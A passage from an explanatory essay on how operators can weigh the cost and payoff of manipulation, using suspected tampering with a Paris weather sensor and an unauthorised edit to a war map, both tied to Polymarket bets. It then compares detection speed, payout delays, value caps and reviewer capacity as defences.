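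On the evening of 15 April 2026, the temperature reading jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports a similar jump on 6 April and about $1.4 million in bets on the two days combined, more than twice the usual volume for each. According to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026), one trader bet $119 on 15 April and made a profit of $21,398. The firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area recorded the spike. The French weather service complained to the police, who were still investigating when these reports appeared. The suggestion that someone used a hair dryer was only an online rumour.

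If someone did tamper with the sensor, the attack was probably cheap. Even if the equipment and the trip cost $500, the margin was about 0.02, leaving aside the risk of punishment. A year earlier, an engineer listing reasons to tamper with the sensor might have found none. Then strangers started to bet on the readings, which the weather service had no say in, and the margin collapsed without first declining towards one over many months.

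A similar case occurred five months earlier. The Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, publishes a map of the fighting in Ukraine that Polymarket used to settle bets. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that an edit in November 2025 showed a Russian advance in the town of Myrnohrad, on which people had bet $1.3 million. The edit was gone by the next morning, but the winners already had their money. The institute confirmed that the edit was unauthorised and objected to the use of its maps for betting. Nobody has shown that the person who made the edit profited, but the cost to break was close to zero for someone who could already change the map.

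Polymarket switched its Paris bets to a sensor at another airport, Le Bourget, which may be harder to reach, but the prize is as large as before. Using the median reading from three stations would have defeated the April spike, because only one station would have been wrong. An attacker would have had to tamper with two. In July, *France blocks access to Polymarket website* (Kar-Gupta, 2026) reported that the French gambling regulator had blocked the site, partly because people could manipulate some of the outcomes.

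An operator can prepare for some of these prizes. Staff who plan a promotion, a new payout or a new use of existing data can work out its effect on the margin before it starts, as PayPal could have done with its sign-up bonus. For prizes that outsiders create, the best available precaution is to search regularly for bets, contracts and other services that depend on the operator's data, though this won't catch every case in time.

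### Choosing a response

The most useful change depends on what the operator has learned about the attack. If a test shows that a break keeps working for a long time, faster detection and repair should come first. In the marketplace example, noticing the trick after 25 accounts instead of 100 cuts its value from $10,000 to $2,500, which raises the margin from 20 to 80 and adds six months to the forecast. But faster detection also hurts honest sellers whom the system flags by mistake. In a marketplace with 20,000 sellers, wrongly suspending one in 200 each month locks out 100 sellers until someone reviews their cases.

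Payout delays make more sense if most of the payoff is money withdrawn before the victims complain. Suppose that half of the remaining thefts are discovered every two days. Holding payments for six days can then stop seven-eighths of the thefts, which cuts the $75 that a cheat takes from buyers to about $9. The margin rises from 20 to about 58. An honest seller with sales of $10,000 a week then has about $8,600 tied up at any time. Borrowing that amount at 20 percent interest costs about $1,700 a year, or a third of a percent of sales. An established shop can tolerate this, but it may be too much for a new one that has to pay its suppliers first. The larger balance also makes the account that holds it a better target.

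When the payoff could jump, or estimates of it differ by a factor of ten, limiting the value at risk is the safest choice because it works even if the estimates are wrong. The limit has to apply to the combined total for everyone who has passed only the ordinary check. If the marketplace pays these sellers no more than $5,000 in total before it checks them more thoroughly, the trick can't earn more than that from payouts, however many accounts the cheat opens. But honest newcomers share the same $5,000, so if they normally earn $20,000 in that time, three-quarters of their payouts are delayed. A cheat can also use up the allowance to keep them out. Limits based on trust between individual traders avoid a shared allowance, but they also block honest payments.

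If bursts of cases take longer and longer to clear, the operator needs spare enforcement capacity. With 95 cases arriving each week, raising weekly capacity from 100 to 120 shortens recovery from a burst of 100 cases from 20 weeks to four. At $15 a case, the extra capacity costs about $15,600 a year, or 31 cents per user on a platform with 50,000 users. Honest users also get faster answers when they appeal. But the extra reviewers will seem unnecessary in most weeks, so a manager looking for savings may well cut them first.

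Platforms tend to fund reviewers after scandals. According to NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026), by October 2026 Polymarket had hired a former FBI official and investigated dozens of bets related to the American midterm elections. At least two cases had gone to the federal regulator. Throwaway accounts would make such investigations a weaker deterrent, so a platform that relies on investigators also has to know who its customers are. Honest users then have to hand over identity documents before they can bet.
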